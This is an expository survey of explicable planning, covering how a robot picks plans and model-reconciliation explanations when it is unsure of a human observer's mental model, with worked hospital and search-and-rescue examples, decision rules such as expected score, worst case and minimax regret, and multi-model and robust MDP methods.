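# Explicable planning when the human's mental model is uncertain: choosing plans and explanations that hold across a set of candidate models

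## Explicable plans, mental models and why one estimate may fail

Explicable planning is a branch of automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. An ordinary planner looks for the most efficient sequence. An explicable planner also considers how far the sequence departs from what a human observer would expect, based on their beliefs about the machine. Most of the literature is about robots, but the same methods apply to software agents. A difficulty throughout the field is that the machine cannot observe the person's beliefs directly.

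A constructed example shows where the surprise comes from. A delivery robot has to take a medical kit from the entrance of a hospital to a ward. The shortest route, the north corridor, would take 6 minutes, but rubble from building work blocks it. Going through the loading bay and up a ramp takes 10 minutes, and going through the east wing takes 13, so the robot goes by the loading bay. A supervisor is following it on a screen, but her map predates the building work, so she thinks the north corridor is open. She sees the robot take four minutes longer than it needs to, for no apparent reason.

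Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, ran experiments on a similar situation in a disaster zone. A robot searches a damaged building while a human commander directs it from outside. The commander's map is out of date because some paths have collapsed and others have opened up. Reporting every change would overload the commander, who has a whole operation to run, so the robot's map and the commander's increasingly differ, and eventually the robot does something that looks wrong to the commander.

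### Plans, policies and the two models

Classical planning describes the world with facts that are either true or false, and a state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can take it), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and a cost. A planning problem consists of these facts and actions, an initial state, and a goal, meaning the facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the robot takes it and the goal holds at the end, and it is optimal if no valid plan costs less.

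In the hospital, the action "climb ramp" requires "robot at loading bay" and has a cost of 5. It makes "robot at loading bay" false and "robot at ward" true. In the initial state, the robot and the kit are at the entrance, and the goal is "kit at ward".

Classical planning assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, while a Markov decision process (MDP) allows for chance. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Its solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The return of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average.

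On a wet ramp, for instance, "climb" might succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the robot at the bottom. Each minute might reduce the reward by one point, and a delivery might add 20.

Explicable planning uses two descriptions of this kind. The robot's model describes its actions, initial state, goals and costs, and the planner treats it as the best available account of the truth. The mental model is what the observer believes the robot's model to be. The two can differ in any of these parts. The supervisor is wrong about the initial state, but another observer could be wrong about what an action requires, what it costs or what the robot is trying to do. The mental model may also contain plans that the robot cannot carry out, such as driving through rubble. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) therefore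 use the mental model as a guide to what people expect and the robot's model to decide what is possible.

### Measuring surprise

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced the idea of explicability in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), which later papers usually cite in its 2017 version. In their example, a robot has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if moving around is hard for it, breaking the bulbs may be the lowest-cost plan. They proposed that the robot minimise the cost of its plan plus a weight, α, times the distance between that plan and the one the human anticipates.

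They could not compute that distance directly because they did not have the human's mental model, which they called "inherently hidden". Instead they asked people to label each action in sample plans with the task it seemed to serve, and trained a statistical model to predict the labels for new plans. An action with no label counts as inexplicable, such as a rover driving straight back to the square it has just left. The explicability of a plan is the share of its actions that have a label.

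A year later Kulkarni and colleagues took the other road. They assumed that the robot has the mental model, defined the expected plans as the optimal plans in it, and measured how far the robot's plan lies from them. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book drawn largely from about five years of research at their Arizona State University laboratory, put the definition in a general form. In its simplest version the inexplicability score of a plan π is

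IE(π) = min D(π, π′), over all plans π′ that the observer expects,

where D is some distance between plans. Only the nearest expected plan counts, because an observer who would accept any of several routes has no cause for surprise when the robot takes one of them. A score of zero means that the plan is fully expected, and explicability falls as the score rises.

The definition does not specify D. The simplest option is the cost difference, which is the cost of the robot's plan in the mental model minus the cost of the lowest-cost plan in that model. In the supervisor's model, the loading-bay plan scores 10 − 6 = 4, and the east-wing plan would score 13 − 6 = 7.

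Another option is to compare the sets of actions in the two plans, ignoring their order. The distance is one minus the fraction of their distinct actions that appear in both. The loading-bay plan (load kit, drive to loading bay, climb ramp, unload kit) and the expected plan (load kit, drive along north corridor, unload kit) share two of five distinct actions, so the distance is 0.6. The east-wing plan has only one driving action and shares two of four, so its distance is 0.5. The east-wing plan is the longer detour, but this measure rates it as less surprising only because the modeller counted climbing the ramp as a separate action.

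Nobody knows in advance how a given person will compare plans, so Kulkarni and colleagues combined three distances between plans, based on their action sets, their causal links (which action supplies the precondition of the next), and the states they pass through. They had people mark each action in sample plans as explicable or not, then fitted a regression to predict the resulting scores from the three distances.

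For an MDP, the natural measure is the best return any policy could achieve in the observer's MDP minus the return the robot's policy would achieve there. In the hospital, where actions are deterministic and rewards are not discounted, the north corridor gives a return of 20 − 6 = 14 and the loading bay gives 20 − 10 = 10, so the gap is 4, the same as the cost difference. The two measures can differ when actions can fail or later rewards are discounted.

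Measuring by return assumes a rational observer who can work out the best policy in her own MDP and expects the robot to follow it. Cost difference makes the same assumption about plans. This is a strong assumption, and Sreedharan and colleagues concede that most of the field relies on it. The exceptions mainly use "noisy-rational" models, in which a person leans towards expecting better behaviour but doesn't always expect the best. People also have views about how well a robot plans. The book gives the example of a toddler who makes an optimal chess move, which is surprising because the move is good. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) studies people who write the wrong reward function because they misunderstand the robot. It uses a separate planning function for the policies a person expects, so it can represent her beliefs about the robot's planning ability as well as her beliefs about the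 task.

Explicability differs from legibility, which *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) defines as choosing actions that let an observer tell the robot's real goal from other candidate goals. The supervisor already knows the kit is going to the ward, but she cannot make sense of the route.

### Conforming and explaining

When the two models differ, the robot can either act as the observer expects or correct the beliefs that make its plan look wrong. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) compared these options and introduced the term "model reconciliation" for the second.

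To act as expected, the robot searches the plans it can execute for one with a low inexplicability score. Some planners minimise a weighted sum of cost and score, as Zhang and colleagues proposed. Others minimise the score first. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) shows that the second approach reduces to an ordinary planning problem in which every fact appears twice, once as it is for the robot and once as the human believes it to be.

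The search is more complicated when the score comes from comparing plans action by action, because a partial plan's score is a poor guide to the score of the whole plan. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left, parks and only then switches on its left indicator, so everything looks normal until the last action. Their planner therefore keeps searching after finding its first solution, up to a limit on cost.

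Conforming has a harder limit that no search can overcome. In the hospital, the only plan with a score of zero runs through the rubble. The lowest score the robot can achieve through its behaviour alone is 4, and to do better it has to tell the supervisor something.

Chakraborti and colleagues studied how much a robot should explain to an observer, using the Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. The Fetch must tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it risks toppling over. To an observer who does not know this, tucking the arm looks like a pointless extra action in the plan "pick up block, tuck arm, move, put down block". The robot only needs to tell her that moving requires a tucked arm. Once she accepts this, the shorter plan she had in mind is no longer valid, and the robot's plan is the shortest one left.

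To find such corrections automatically, they write each model as a set of small statements, such as "move has the precondition hand-tucked". The search starts from the mental model. Each step adds or removes one statement to bring it closer to the robot's model, so the explanation never contradicts the robot's model. After each step, the program solves the updated problem and checks whether the robot's plan is now optimal in it. The smallest set of corrections that passes this check is the minimally complete explanation. "Complete" means that no other plan is better than the robot's in the updated mental model, although the observer will in general still have other false beliefs.

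Some evidence suggests that people explain things this way when they have to be brief. In the 2018 study by Chakraborti and colleagues, 22 participants played the robot and explained 12 plans each by annotating a teammate's faulty map. The twelve who had no instruction to be brief mostly gave every difference between the maps. The ten whom the experimenters asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. This support is modest because the instruction to minimise partly explains the result, and the maps were small enough that full disclosure took little effort. Still, the study suggests that people can find the decisive correction without an algorithm.

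Several explanations may tie for shortest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users value some corrections more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent. A shortest explanation can also fail when the observer learns more about the robot's model. Suppose the Fetch's observer later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still does not know that tucking the arm lowers it. She will now expect a separate crouching action, and the plan she had accepted will look wrong again. A slightly longer explanation, stating both that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso, would have prevented this and would hold whatever else she learned about the robot's model. The minimally complete explanation is short because it depends on the rest of her mental model being what the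 robot supposes.

Recent work has moved this framework closer to real use. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats behaviour and speech as two ways to shrink the gap between the robot's model and the user's expectations, and selects the statement that adds most to the user's understanding. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) applies reconciliation to assistive robots that share control with their user and schedule one action at a time. A false belief in this setting may concern general knowledge about objects, the current state of the room or what an action requires, and the robot keeps a separate model for each.

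### What a wrong estimate does

Both remedies start from the mental model, and the early papers assumed that the robot has it. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that in practice a robot would have to learn the model, but they set that problem aside to concentrate on generating explanations. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, a later survey by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, distinguishes the true mental model from the robot's approximation of it but uses a single symbol for both, because the robot has access only to the approximation. A planner built this way works from a point estimate, which is one mental model that it treats as true.

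Relying on one estimate of the human's mental model is sometimes reasonable. Factories and homes often have a settled way to do a job, so a designer can write the mental model from those norms. In search and rescue, the robot and the commander may start with the same map, so the robot can use the original map as its estimate of what the commander believes. The estimate is wrong when the observer has learned something it leaves out, or has not learned something it includes.

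Suppose the hospital sent out a bulletin this morning reporting the rubble in the north corridor and warning of ice on the loading-bay ramp, which would lengthen that route from 10 minutes to 18. A porter has since cleared the ice. The robot's model is up to date, and its point estimate is that the supervisor has read the bulletin. In that mental model, the north corridor is blocked, the loading-bay route takes 18 minutes and the best route is through the east wing, at 13 minutes. In fact, she never opened the bulletin and still has her old map. The scores below use cost difference.

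| Route | Actual time | Score if she read the bulletin | Score given what she believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading bay | 10 minutes | 5 | 4 |
| East wing | 13 minutes | 0 | 7 |

With a weight of 1 on the score, the robot compares 10 + 5 = 15 for the loading bay with 13 + 0 = 13 for the east wing. It takes the east wing, which adds three minutes, to make its route look sensible. But the supervisor expected the north corridor, so the east wing seems seven minutes too long to her, while the loading bay would have seemed only four minutes too long. A planner that ignored her expectations would have taken the loading bay, which is faster and less surprising.

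With a weight below 0.6, the robot would have stayed with the loading bay, because the gain predicted from the wrong estimate would not have outweighed the detour. So in this example, the wrong estimate hurts the designer who cares more about being understood.

An explanation based on a wrong estimate can also fail. If the robot takes the loading bay and assumes the supervisor has read the bulletin, the minimally complete explanation is that the ice has gone. But the supervisor who is actually watching never heard of any ice, so this corrects nothing for her, and she still wants to know what is wrong with the north corridor. She needs to be told about the rubble, which the robot left out because its estimate of her model already included it.

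### Keeping more than one model

When the robot is unsure which mental model the observer holds, it can keep a set of candidate models instead of a single estimate and look for a plan or explanation that does acceptably across the set. In the hospital example, the set has two models, one for a supervisor who read the bulletin and one for a supervisor who did not.

Published systems build these sets in different ways:

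- an annotated model marks particular preconditions, effects or initial facts as uncertain, so that k open questions stand for 2^k candidate models;
- a set of abstractions holds versions of the robot's model at different levels of detail, for listeners with different expertise;
- a probability distribution attaches a likelihood to each candidate;
- learned user types sort earlier users into a few groups, and the robot has to work out which group the present one belongs to.

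With a set of candidate models, the robot still needs a rule for choosing a route, because a route that does well on average across the set may do badly under one of the models.

It also matters whose uncertainty the set describes. Several people with different beliefs may watch the same robot. The set then contains mental models that are all actually held, so questioning any one person won't narrow it. A robot can sometimes treat these people separately. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a robot that stores, for each action, the actions a user expects next, and explains itself whenever its next action is not among them. The method allows a separate store for each user. The observer may also be unsure what the robot can do or wants. Sreedharan and colleagues represent her uncertainty, rather than the robot's, as a set of possible robot models with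 her own prior probabilities over them.

The candidate set here addresses a narrower problem than either of these. There is one observer with a definite mental model, and the robot does not know which model she has. It has to pick a route without knowing whether the supervisor has read the bulletin.

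## Three routes and two possible observers: comparing the decision rules

A robot with two candidate models could average a route's scores under them, weighting each score by the probability that the observer holds that model, or it could consider only the worse (higher) score. In the hospital example, these rules can lead to different routes. The loading bay scores 5 if the supervisor read the bulletin and 4 if she did not, while the east wing scores 0 if she read it and 7 if she did not. A robot that considers only the worse score takes the loading bay. A robot that averages takes the east wing if the probability that she read the bulletin is above 3/8, because the east wing then has the lower average.

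In that example, the better route depends on which of the two possible supervisors is observing. The differences between the rules are easier to see with a third route that neither supervisor expects but neither finds very surprising.

### Averages and worst cases

The numbers in this example are made up. A robot can take route A (10 minutes), B (12 minutes) or C (16 minutes). The observer holds one of two mental models, M1 or M2. The scores are again differences in travel time, in minutes.

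| Route | Cost to the robot | Score under M1 | Score under M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 16 | 3 | 4 |

An observer with M1 expects B, and one with M2 expects A. Let p be the probability that she holds M1. The expected scores are

A: 8p + 0(1 − p) = 8p

B: 0p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 10p

C: 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p

A and C tie when 8p = 4 − p, which gives p = 4/9. C and B tie when 4 − p = 10 − 10p, which gives p = 2/3. So A has the lowest expected score when p is below 4/9, C when p is between 4/9 and 2/3, and B when p is above 2/3.

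A robot that relies on a point estimate treats the more likely model as certain. It takes A when p is below 1/2 and B when p is above 1/2. It never takes C, because C is not the best route under either model. At p = 0.6 it takes B and predicts a score of 0, but B's expected score is 4.0, compared with 3.4 for C. The error is largest just above p = 1/2, where B averages about 5 and C about 3.5.

The worst-case rule doesn't use p. The highest scores of the three routes are 8, 10 and 4, so the robot always takes C. Even at p = 0.95 it takes C, which averages 3.05, when B would average 0.5. That is a much worse average in exchange for avoiding a 5% chance of scoring 10. The rule may still be worth using if one bad surprise does lasting damage, for instance because a startled operator would hit the emergency stop.

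To use the expected score, the designer needs a value for p. In her doctoral thesis on decisions with several rival models, Steimle lists some options: expert judgement, an estimated probability distribution, weights that the designer varies to see what changes, or equal weights when no model is more credible than another. A rough value is often enough. Here, the designer would choose C for any p between 4/9 and 2/3, which includes equal weights.

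Averaging can also rule out a compromise whatever the value of p. Suppose C scored 5 under both models, so that its average was always 5. The lower of A's and B's averages is never more than 40/9, or about 4.4, which occurs at p = 5/9. C would therefore never be the best route on average, although its worst score of 5 would be well below the other routes' worst scores of 8 and 10.

Both rules so far ignore how long the routes take. If the robot adds a route's time in minutes to its expected score, with a weight of 1 on the score, the totals at p = 0.6 are 14.8 for A, 16 for B and 19.4 for C, so it takes A. C has the lowest total only when the weight exceeds about 6.7. If the robot uses the worst score instead of the expected one, a weight above 1.5 is enough for it to accept C's six extra minutes.

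### A third possible observer

Now suppose the observer might hold a third model, M3. In M3 she expects a route that the robot cannot take, so every available route surprises her. A scores 9, B scores 12 and C scores 14.

The worst scores are now 9 for A, 12 for B and 14 for C, so the robot chooses A under the worst-case rule. This is odd, because the robot has switched to A to protect an observer who will be surprised anyway. If the observer actually holds M1, she sees a route that scores 8 instead of one that scores 3.

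The regret rule deals with this by subtracting the surprise the robot could not have avoided. Under each model, a route's regret is its score minus the lowest score of any route the robot can take. That lowest score is 0 under M1 (from B), 0 under M2 (from A) and 9 under M3 (from A). The robot takes the route whose largest regret across the models is smallest. This kind of rule is known as minimax regret. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, credit Ahmed and colleagues (2017) with proposing it for sets of MDPs.

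| Route | Scores under M1, M2, M3 | Worst score | Regrets under M1, M2, M3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 0, 9 | 9 | 8, 0, 0 | 8 |
| B | 0, 10, 12 | 12 | 0, 10, 3 | 10 |
| C | 3, 4, 14 | 14 | 3, 4, 5 | 5 |

Minimax regret also leads to C. With only M1 and M2 in the set, the lowest score under each model is 0, so each route's regret equals its score.

Regret also has a drawback, because it measures how well the robot chose rather than how surprised the observer is. An observer who holds M3 doesn't know that 9 was the best score the robot could manage. She sees C, which scores 14, and is more surprised than she would have been by A.

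The choice based on largest regret can also change when a new route is added, even one the robot won't take. For example, a route D might score 20 under M1, 20 under M2 and 0 under M3. Its largest regret is 20, so the robot won't take it. But D lowers the best available score under M3 from 9 to 0, which raises the largest regret of A to 9 and that of C to 14. The robot now takes A instead of C, although the scores of A and C haven't changed.

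Under the worst-case rule, adding a model to the candidate set can raise a route's worst score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The best score that the robot can guarantee therefore never improves as the set grows. Adding M3 raises it from 4 to 9. The task time nevertheless falls from 16 minutes to 10, because the route that protects against M3 happens to be the fastest. So a designer who adds models as a precaution cannot assume that the robot will become slower.

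The size of this effect doesn't depend on how likely the new model is. Suppose the probabilities are 0.55 for M1, 0.44 for M2 and 0.01 for M3. The expected scores are then 4.49 for A, 4.52 for B and 3.55 for C, so C is still best on average. Under the worst-case rule, however, M3 determines the route despite its 1% probability. Anyone using that rule has to choose the set of models carefully, because the only way to discount a far-fetched model is to leave it out.

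The worst-case rule can also tie a route with a better one. A route that scored 9 under all three models would have the same worst score as A, although A is better under M1 and M2 and no worse under M3. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this can happen with worst-case rules in general. The remedy given there is to choose, among the options tied for the best worst-case score, the one with the best total across the models. No other option can then be at least as good under every model and better under one. Choosing by an average that gives every model a positive weight guarantees this without a tie-break.

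### Choosing a route at random

Go back to M1 and M2 alone, where the worst-case rule leads to C with a guaranteed score of 4. The robot can lower the guarantee by choosing at random. If it takes A with probability q and C otherwise, its average score is

under M1: 8q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 5q

under M2: 0q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 4q

Raising q increases the average under M1 and lowers it under M2, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at q = 1/9, where both averages are 32/9, or about 3.56.

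No other mixture does better, even if it includes B. If p is 4/9, A and C both average 32/9 and B averages 50/9, so any mixture of the three averages at least 32/9. A mixture's average across the two models can't exceed its value under the worse one, so no mixture can guarantee less than 32/9.

However, this improvement exists only in an average over many runs. An observer who watches one delivery sees one route, and no route scores 32/9. Eight times in nine she sees C, as she would have without the randomising. Otherwise she sees A, which scores 0 if she holds M2 and 8 if she holds M1, so the worst score she might witness rises from 4 to 8. For an observer with M1, even the average is worse, since it rises from 3 to 3.56. The guarantee improves only because it depends on the observer with the worse score. Under C that is the observer with M2, whose average falls from 4 to 3.56.

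Repeating the task with the same person doesn't fully justify randomising the route, because a robot that changes its route for no visible reason may itself be puzzling. Grand-Clément makes a similar point about medicine, where a randomised policy would leave part of the treatment choice to a random number generator, which somebody would have to explain to the practitioners.

Randomising never improves the expected score. A mixture of A and C has an average between the averages of A and C, so the better of the two routes does at least as well. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves the same for sets of MDPs with a limited number of steps. For any randomised policy, there is a deterministic policy with an average reward at least as high, though it may use different actions at different times.

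### What knowing the observer is worth

If p = 0.7, the expected scores are 5.6 for A, 3.0 for B and 3.3 for C, so the robot does best with B. If it knew which model the observer held, it would choose B for M1 and A for M2 and score 0 in both cases, reducing the expected score by 3.0.

The difference comes from the order of two operations. Without the knowledge, the robot has to pick one route and then average its score over the models:

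min E = lowest expected score of any single route = 3.0

With the knowledge, it picks the best route for each model, and the average comes afterwards:

E min = expected value of the lowest score under each model = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0

E min can never be higher than min E, because a robot that knows the model can still take the route it would have chosen without knowing. Decision theorists call the gap the expected value of perfect information. If only the score matters, the robot should accept at most this much added score to find out which model she holds, for example by asking her.

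Knowing the observer's model can also save time. At p = 0.6, the robot that doesn't know it takes C, which lasts 16 minutes and has an expected score of 3.4. The robot that knows it takes B 60% of the time and A 40%, averaging 11.2 minutes with a score of 0. The difference between their expected scores rises from 0 at p = 0 to a peak of 32/9 at p = 4/9, then falls back to 0 at p = 1. If M3 were in the set, even a robot that knew the observer's model would score 9 whenever that model was M3.

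It is easy to mistakenly compute E min, the average of the lowest scores, when the problem calls for min E, the lowest average score that a single route can achieve. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* uses E min to rate a workspace where a robot has several tasks. It finds the lowest inexplicability score for each task and averages these scores, weighted by how often each task comes up. This is correct for tasks because the robot knows which one it is doing when it plans, but it doesn't know which of the possible observers is watching. In the three-route example, E min over the observers is 0 at every p, but no single route achieves an average score of 0 unless p is 0 or 1.

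### Averaging over several MDPs

A table can list all three routes, but an MDP can have far too many policies to list. One with 20 states and four actions in each has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, policies, even counting only those in which the robot always takes the same action in a given state. The choice of decision rule then also affects how hard the problem is to solve.

Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, define explicability as the return of the robot's policy in the observer's MDP. Their planner maximises this subject to a performance floor on the task itself, and they assume that the robot knows the one mental model that matters. The expected rule extends their measure to a set of candidates. If Vᵢ(π) is the return of policy π in candidate model i, and λᵢ is the probability of that model, the robot looks for the policy that maximises

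λ₁V₁(π) + λ₂V₂(π) + … + λₙVₙ(π)

This is the same as minimising the expected inexplicability score. The score under model i is the best possible return in that model minus Vᵢ(π), and the best possible return doesn't depend on what the robot does.

Operations researchers already study this weighted sum for a different purpose. In *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton wanted a policy for prescribing blood pressure and cholesterol drugs when published models of cardiovascular risk contradict each other. The policy had to do well on average across the models because the doctor never finds out which is right. The mathematics of the sum is the same for the robot, although its models describe what a person might believe rather than how the world might work.

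The difficulty of the problem depends on what the candidate models disagree about. They may agree on what every action does and disagree only about rewards. For instance, it may be unclear whether the hospital supervisor thinks that ice slows the robot on the ramp, which affects only how many minutes the ramp takes. Grand-Clément shows that the robot can then average the rewards and solve a single ordinary MDP, because the return is linear in the rewards.

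This no longer works if the models differ in their transitions, for example in whether the north corridor leads anywhere. Transitions affect which states the robot reaches, so each model then has its own set of likely futures. The problem becomes NP-hard, even with only two equally weighted models. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Policy Based Branch and Bound* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) attributes the result for problems with no time limit to Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch, and the result for a fixed number of steps to Steimle and her co-authors.

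Accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid this in general. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* shows that the problem is hard with just three steps, and that guaranteeing even slightly more than 7/8 of the best average reward is NP-hard. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of MDPs, so it shows hardness only for the worst instances, and a robot's problem may be much easier. The number of candidate models in the proof also grows with the size of the puzzle, whereas a robot may have only a few.

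Several algorithms exist for problems of moderate size. One exact method writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state at each time, a value for each state in each model, and constraints that force every model to use the same actions. Steimle and Ahluwalia's group reported in 2021 that this method had worked only for small problems, and proposed a branch-and-bound search instead. The search fixes the actions in some states and finds the best actions in the rest separately for each model, which is easy because each model is then an ordinary MDP. The result bounds how good any shared policy with those fixed actions can be, so the search can drop the branch if this bound is worse than a policy it has already found. In the three-route example, the bound starts out as E min.

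On test problems about machine maintenance, the branch-and-bound search beat the mixed-integer methods. In the same tests, a policy that took all the models into account performed nearly the same as one from a single averaged model when the models were similar. Its advantage was larger when the models differed a lot, but it also took longer to compute.

Faster methods give up the guarantee of finding the best policy. In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024), Su and Petrik repeatedly improve one part of the policy while holding the rest fixed. No pass lowers the average return, and the method ends at a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves. They note that earlier dynamic programming methods for the problem did not guarantee this.

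Most of this work considers only policies that depend on the current state and the time. In principle, a policy that also depends on earlier events can do better. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions and two possible models, in which the action that leads to a reward under one model leads to nothing under the other. A policy without memory can guarantee no more than choosing at random each time, whereas one with memory can choose at random once and use the outcome to select the action that works from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed return is about 4.3 with memory and 2.4 without.

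In explicable planning, that gain would appear in the policy's score but not in the observer's reaction. What the robot sees as it moves depends on the real world, not on what the observer believes. A policy with memory would score well under both candidate models because each score is calculated as if that model were true, so the robot could discover the model and adapt to it. In reality the robot would discover the true state of the hospital and act on that, and an observer who believed otherwise would be as surprised as before. Steimle and colleagues leave out memory because such policies are harder to put into practice. Explicable planning gives a further reason to leave it out, since the score of such a policy can be misleading.

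### Robust MDPs and a belief that keeps changing

The literature on robust MDPs is the obvious source for the worst-case rule. In the standard version, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 how to solve this problem efficiently for many kinds of set.

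Their methods depend on an assumption called rectangularity. In its usual form, this assumption lets the transition probabilities for each state and action take their worst values independently of all the others. As Steimle puts it in her thesis, learning the probabilities for one state and action gives no information about the rest. An algorithm can then deal with one state at a time. It finds the least favourable probabilities for each action, calculates the action's value under them, and keeps the action with the highest value. It repeats this across the states until the values converge.

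One person's belief doesn't have this structure. Suppose a corridor has two doors, and the supervisor thinks that one of them sticks, but the robot doesn't know which one she has in mind. The corridor takes 10 minutes, plus a 6-minute wait for a porter at each door that sticks. A detour takes 18 minutes. Whichever door she thinks sticks, she expects the corridor to take 16 minutes, which is quicker than the detour.

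A rectangular method considers each door separately. It assumes the worst case at each, which is that the door sticks, and so estimates 22 minutes for the corridor. The robot therefore takes the detour, which either possible supervisor would consider two minutes slower than the corridor. The method has guarded against a supervisor who thinks both doors stick, but the candidate set contains no such supervisor. With ten doors, of which the supervisor thinks one sticks, the method would allow for 60 minutes of waiting instead of 6.

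Any set of models can be made rectangular by enlarging it just enough to allow every combination of its parts. Grand-Clément shows that, for a policy that always treats the same state in the same way, the worst case over this larger set equals the worst case over the original set if an adversary can switch models at every step, after seeing where the robot is. In the corridor, the rectangular answer of 22 minutes is therefore right for a supervisor who believes that the first door sticks while the robot is in front of it and changes her mind as soon as it is through, which is not how people revise their beliefs as they watch.

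The rectangular worst case is still useful because the larger set contains all the original models, so the true worst case cannot be worse than the reported one. If the reported worst case is acceptable, the robot needs no further calculation. Otherwise, the robot still doesn't know whether the policy is bad or the estimate is too pessimistic.

Without rectangularity, finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard, according to a 2013 proof by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that Denton (2023) cites in lecture slides. Grand-Clément notes that two candidate models are enough to make it NP-hard. If the candidates disagree only about rewards, a linear program solves the problem, and such programs with thousands of variables are routine. For a short list of candidates, checking a given policy is also simple, because the robot only has to evaluate it in each model and take the worst result. *Multiple-environment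 Markov decision processes* studies the related task of building one controller with guaranteed performance in every environment on a list. It shows that algorithms, some of them efficient, can answer several questions about such controllers, although no algorithm can answer the same questions for partially observable MDPs in general, where the agent can't see the whole state.

A robust MDP solver would also have to optimise something different. The standard version compares returns, and an observer who thinks that everything is slow expects a low return whatever the robot does. Suppose that a delivery is worth 20 points and each minute takes one point off. An observer with M1 thinks that A, B and C take 14, 6 and 9 minutes, and one with M2 thinks that they take 15, 25 and 19. These times produce the scores in the three-route example. The lowest returns are 5 for A, −5 for B and 1 for C,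 so a robust solver would choose A, even though A's worst score is 8 and C's is 4. All three of the lowest returns come from M2, the more pessimistic model, so the solver chooses the route that does best under M2, but an observer with M2 would not have been much surprised by C.

The remedy is to subtract each model's best possible return before comparing, which turns the returns back into inexplicability scores. Ahmed and colleagues minimise this difference for rival models of the world and call it regret. When the candidates differ only in their rewards, the subtraction adds one constant per model to the linear program without making it harder to solve.

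Few published planners seem to optimise worst-case explicability directly. Hanni and colleagues work with one known mental model. So does the method for designing workspaces, which averages over tasks, and so does the book by Sreedharan and colleagues when it extends explicable planning to workspace design. The worst-case rule in the three-route example therefore extends these methods, and no experiment with them shows how people would respond to a robot that followed it.

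The closest existing method is probably the branch-and-bound search by Steimle and colleagues, who say it needs only small changes to maximise the return under the worst model. To use it for explicability, a designer would use the observer's possible MDPs as the models, subtract each MDP's best return from the policy's return in that MDP, and limit how much task performance the robot may give up. Hanni and colleagues warn that methods which only maximise a weighted sum over several MDPs can return policies that are unsafe or that look poor in the human's model. A worst-case search over the observer's beliefs alone would not rule out unsafe policies either.

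## One explanation for sixteen possible beliefs: a search-and-rescue robot

In the three-route example, the robot dealt with its uncertainty about the observer by taking a slower route. It could instead have kept its best route and looked for an explanation that works whichever model she has. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) developed a way to find such an explanation in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*.

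In their example, a robot in a damaged building has to travel from P1 to P5 and collect data there. It doesn't know exactly what the human commander outside believes, but it does know that any disagreement must concern one of four conditions:

- whether the path from P1 to P9 is clear;
- whether the path from P4 to P5 is clear;
- whether the robot can use its hands;
- whether it needs a hand to clear rubble.

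Each condition may or may not hold in her model, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidates.

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in a mental model. It suits only the candidate it was computed for. The robot could compute one for each of the sixteen candidates, but it wouldn't know which one to give. Giving them all isn't safe either, because a correction that helps one listener can confuse another.

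Suppose one possible observer of the Fetch knows nothing about why it tucks its arm before moving, and another knows only that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The uninformed observer only needs to hear that moving requires a tucked arm. The better-informed observer will accept the plan if she hears that moving requires a lowered torso, because no other way of lowering it is quicker than tucking the arm. But if the uninformed observer hears both statements, she will expect a separate crouching action that the plan doesn't contain. The robot therefore needs a single set of corrections checked against every candidate model. The statement about the tucked arm would be enough for both observers.

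### Annotated models and robustness

Sreedharan and colleagues describe all the candidates at once with an annotated model, a planning model in which some conditions are "possible" rather than known. A possible condition can be a precondition or effect of an action, a fact in the initial state, or part of the goal. Deciding whether each possible condition holds turns the annotated model into an ordinary one. The completion set contains every model that can result.

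Each possible condition f also has a probability p(f) that it really is in the observer's model. The likelihood of a model M in the completion set is

L(M) = product of p(f) over the possible conditions in M × product of 1 − p(f) over the possible conditions not in M.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way treats the conditions as independent.

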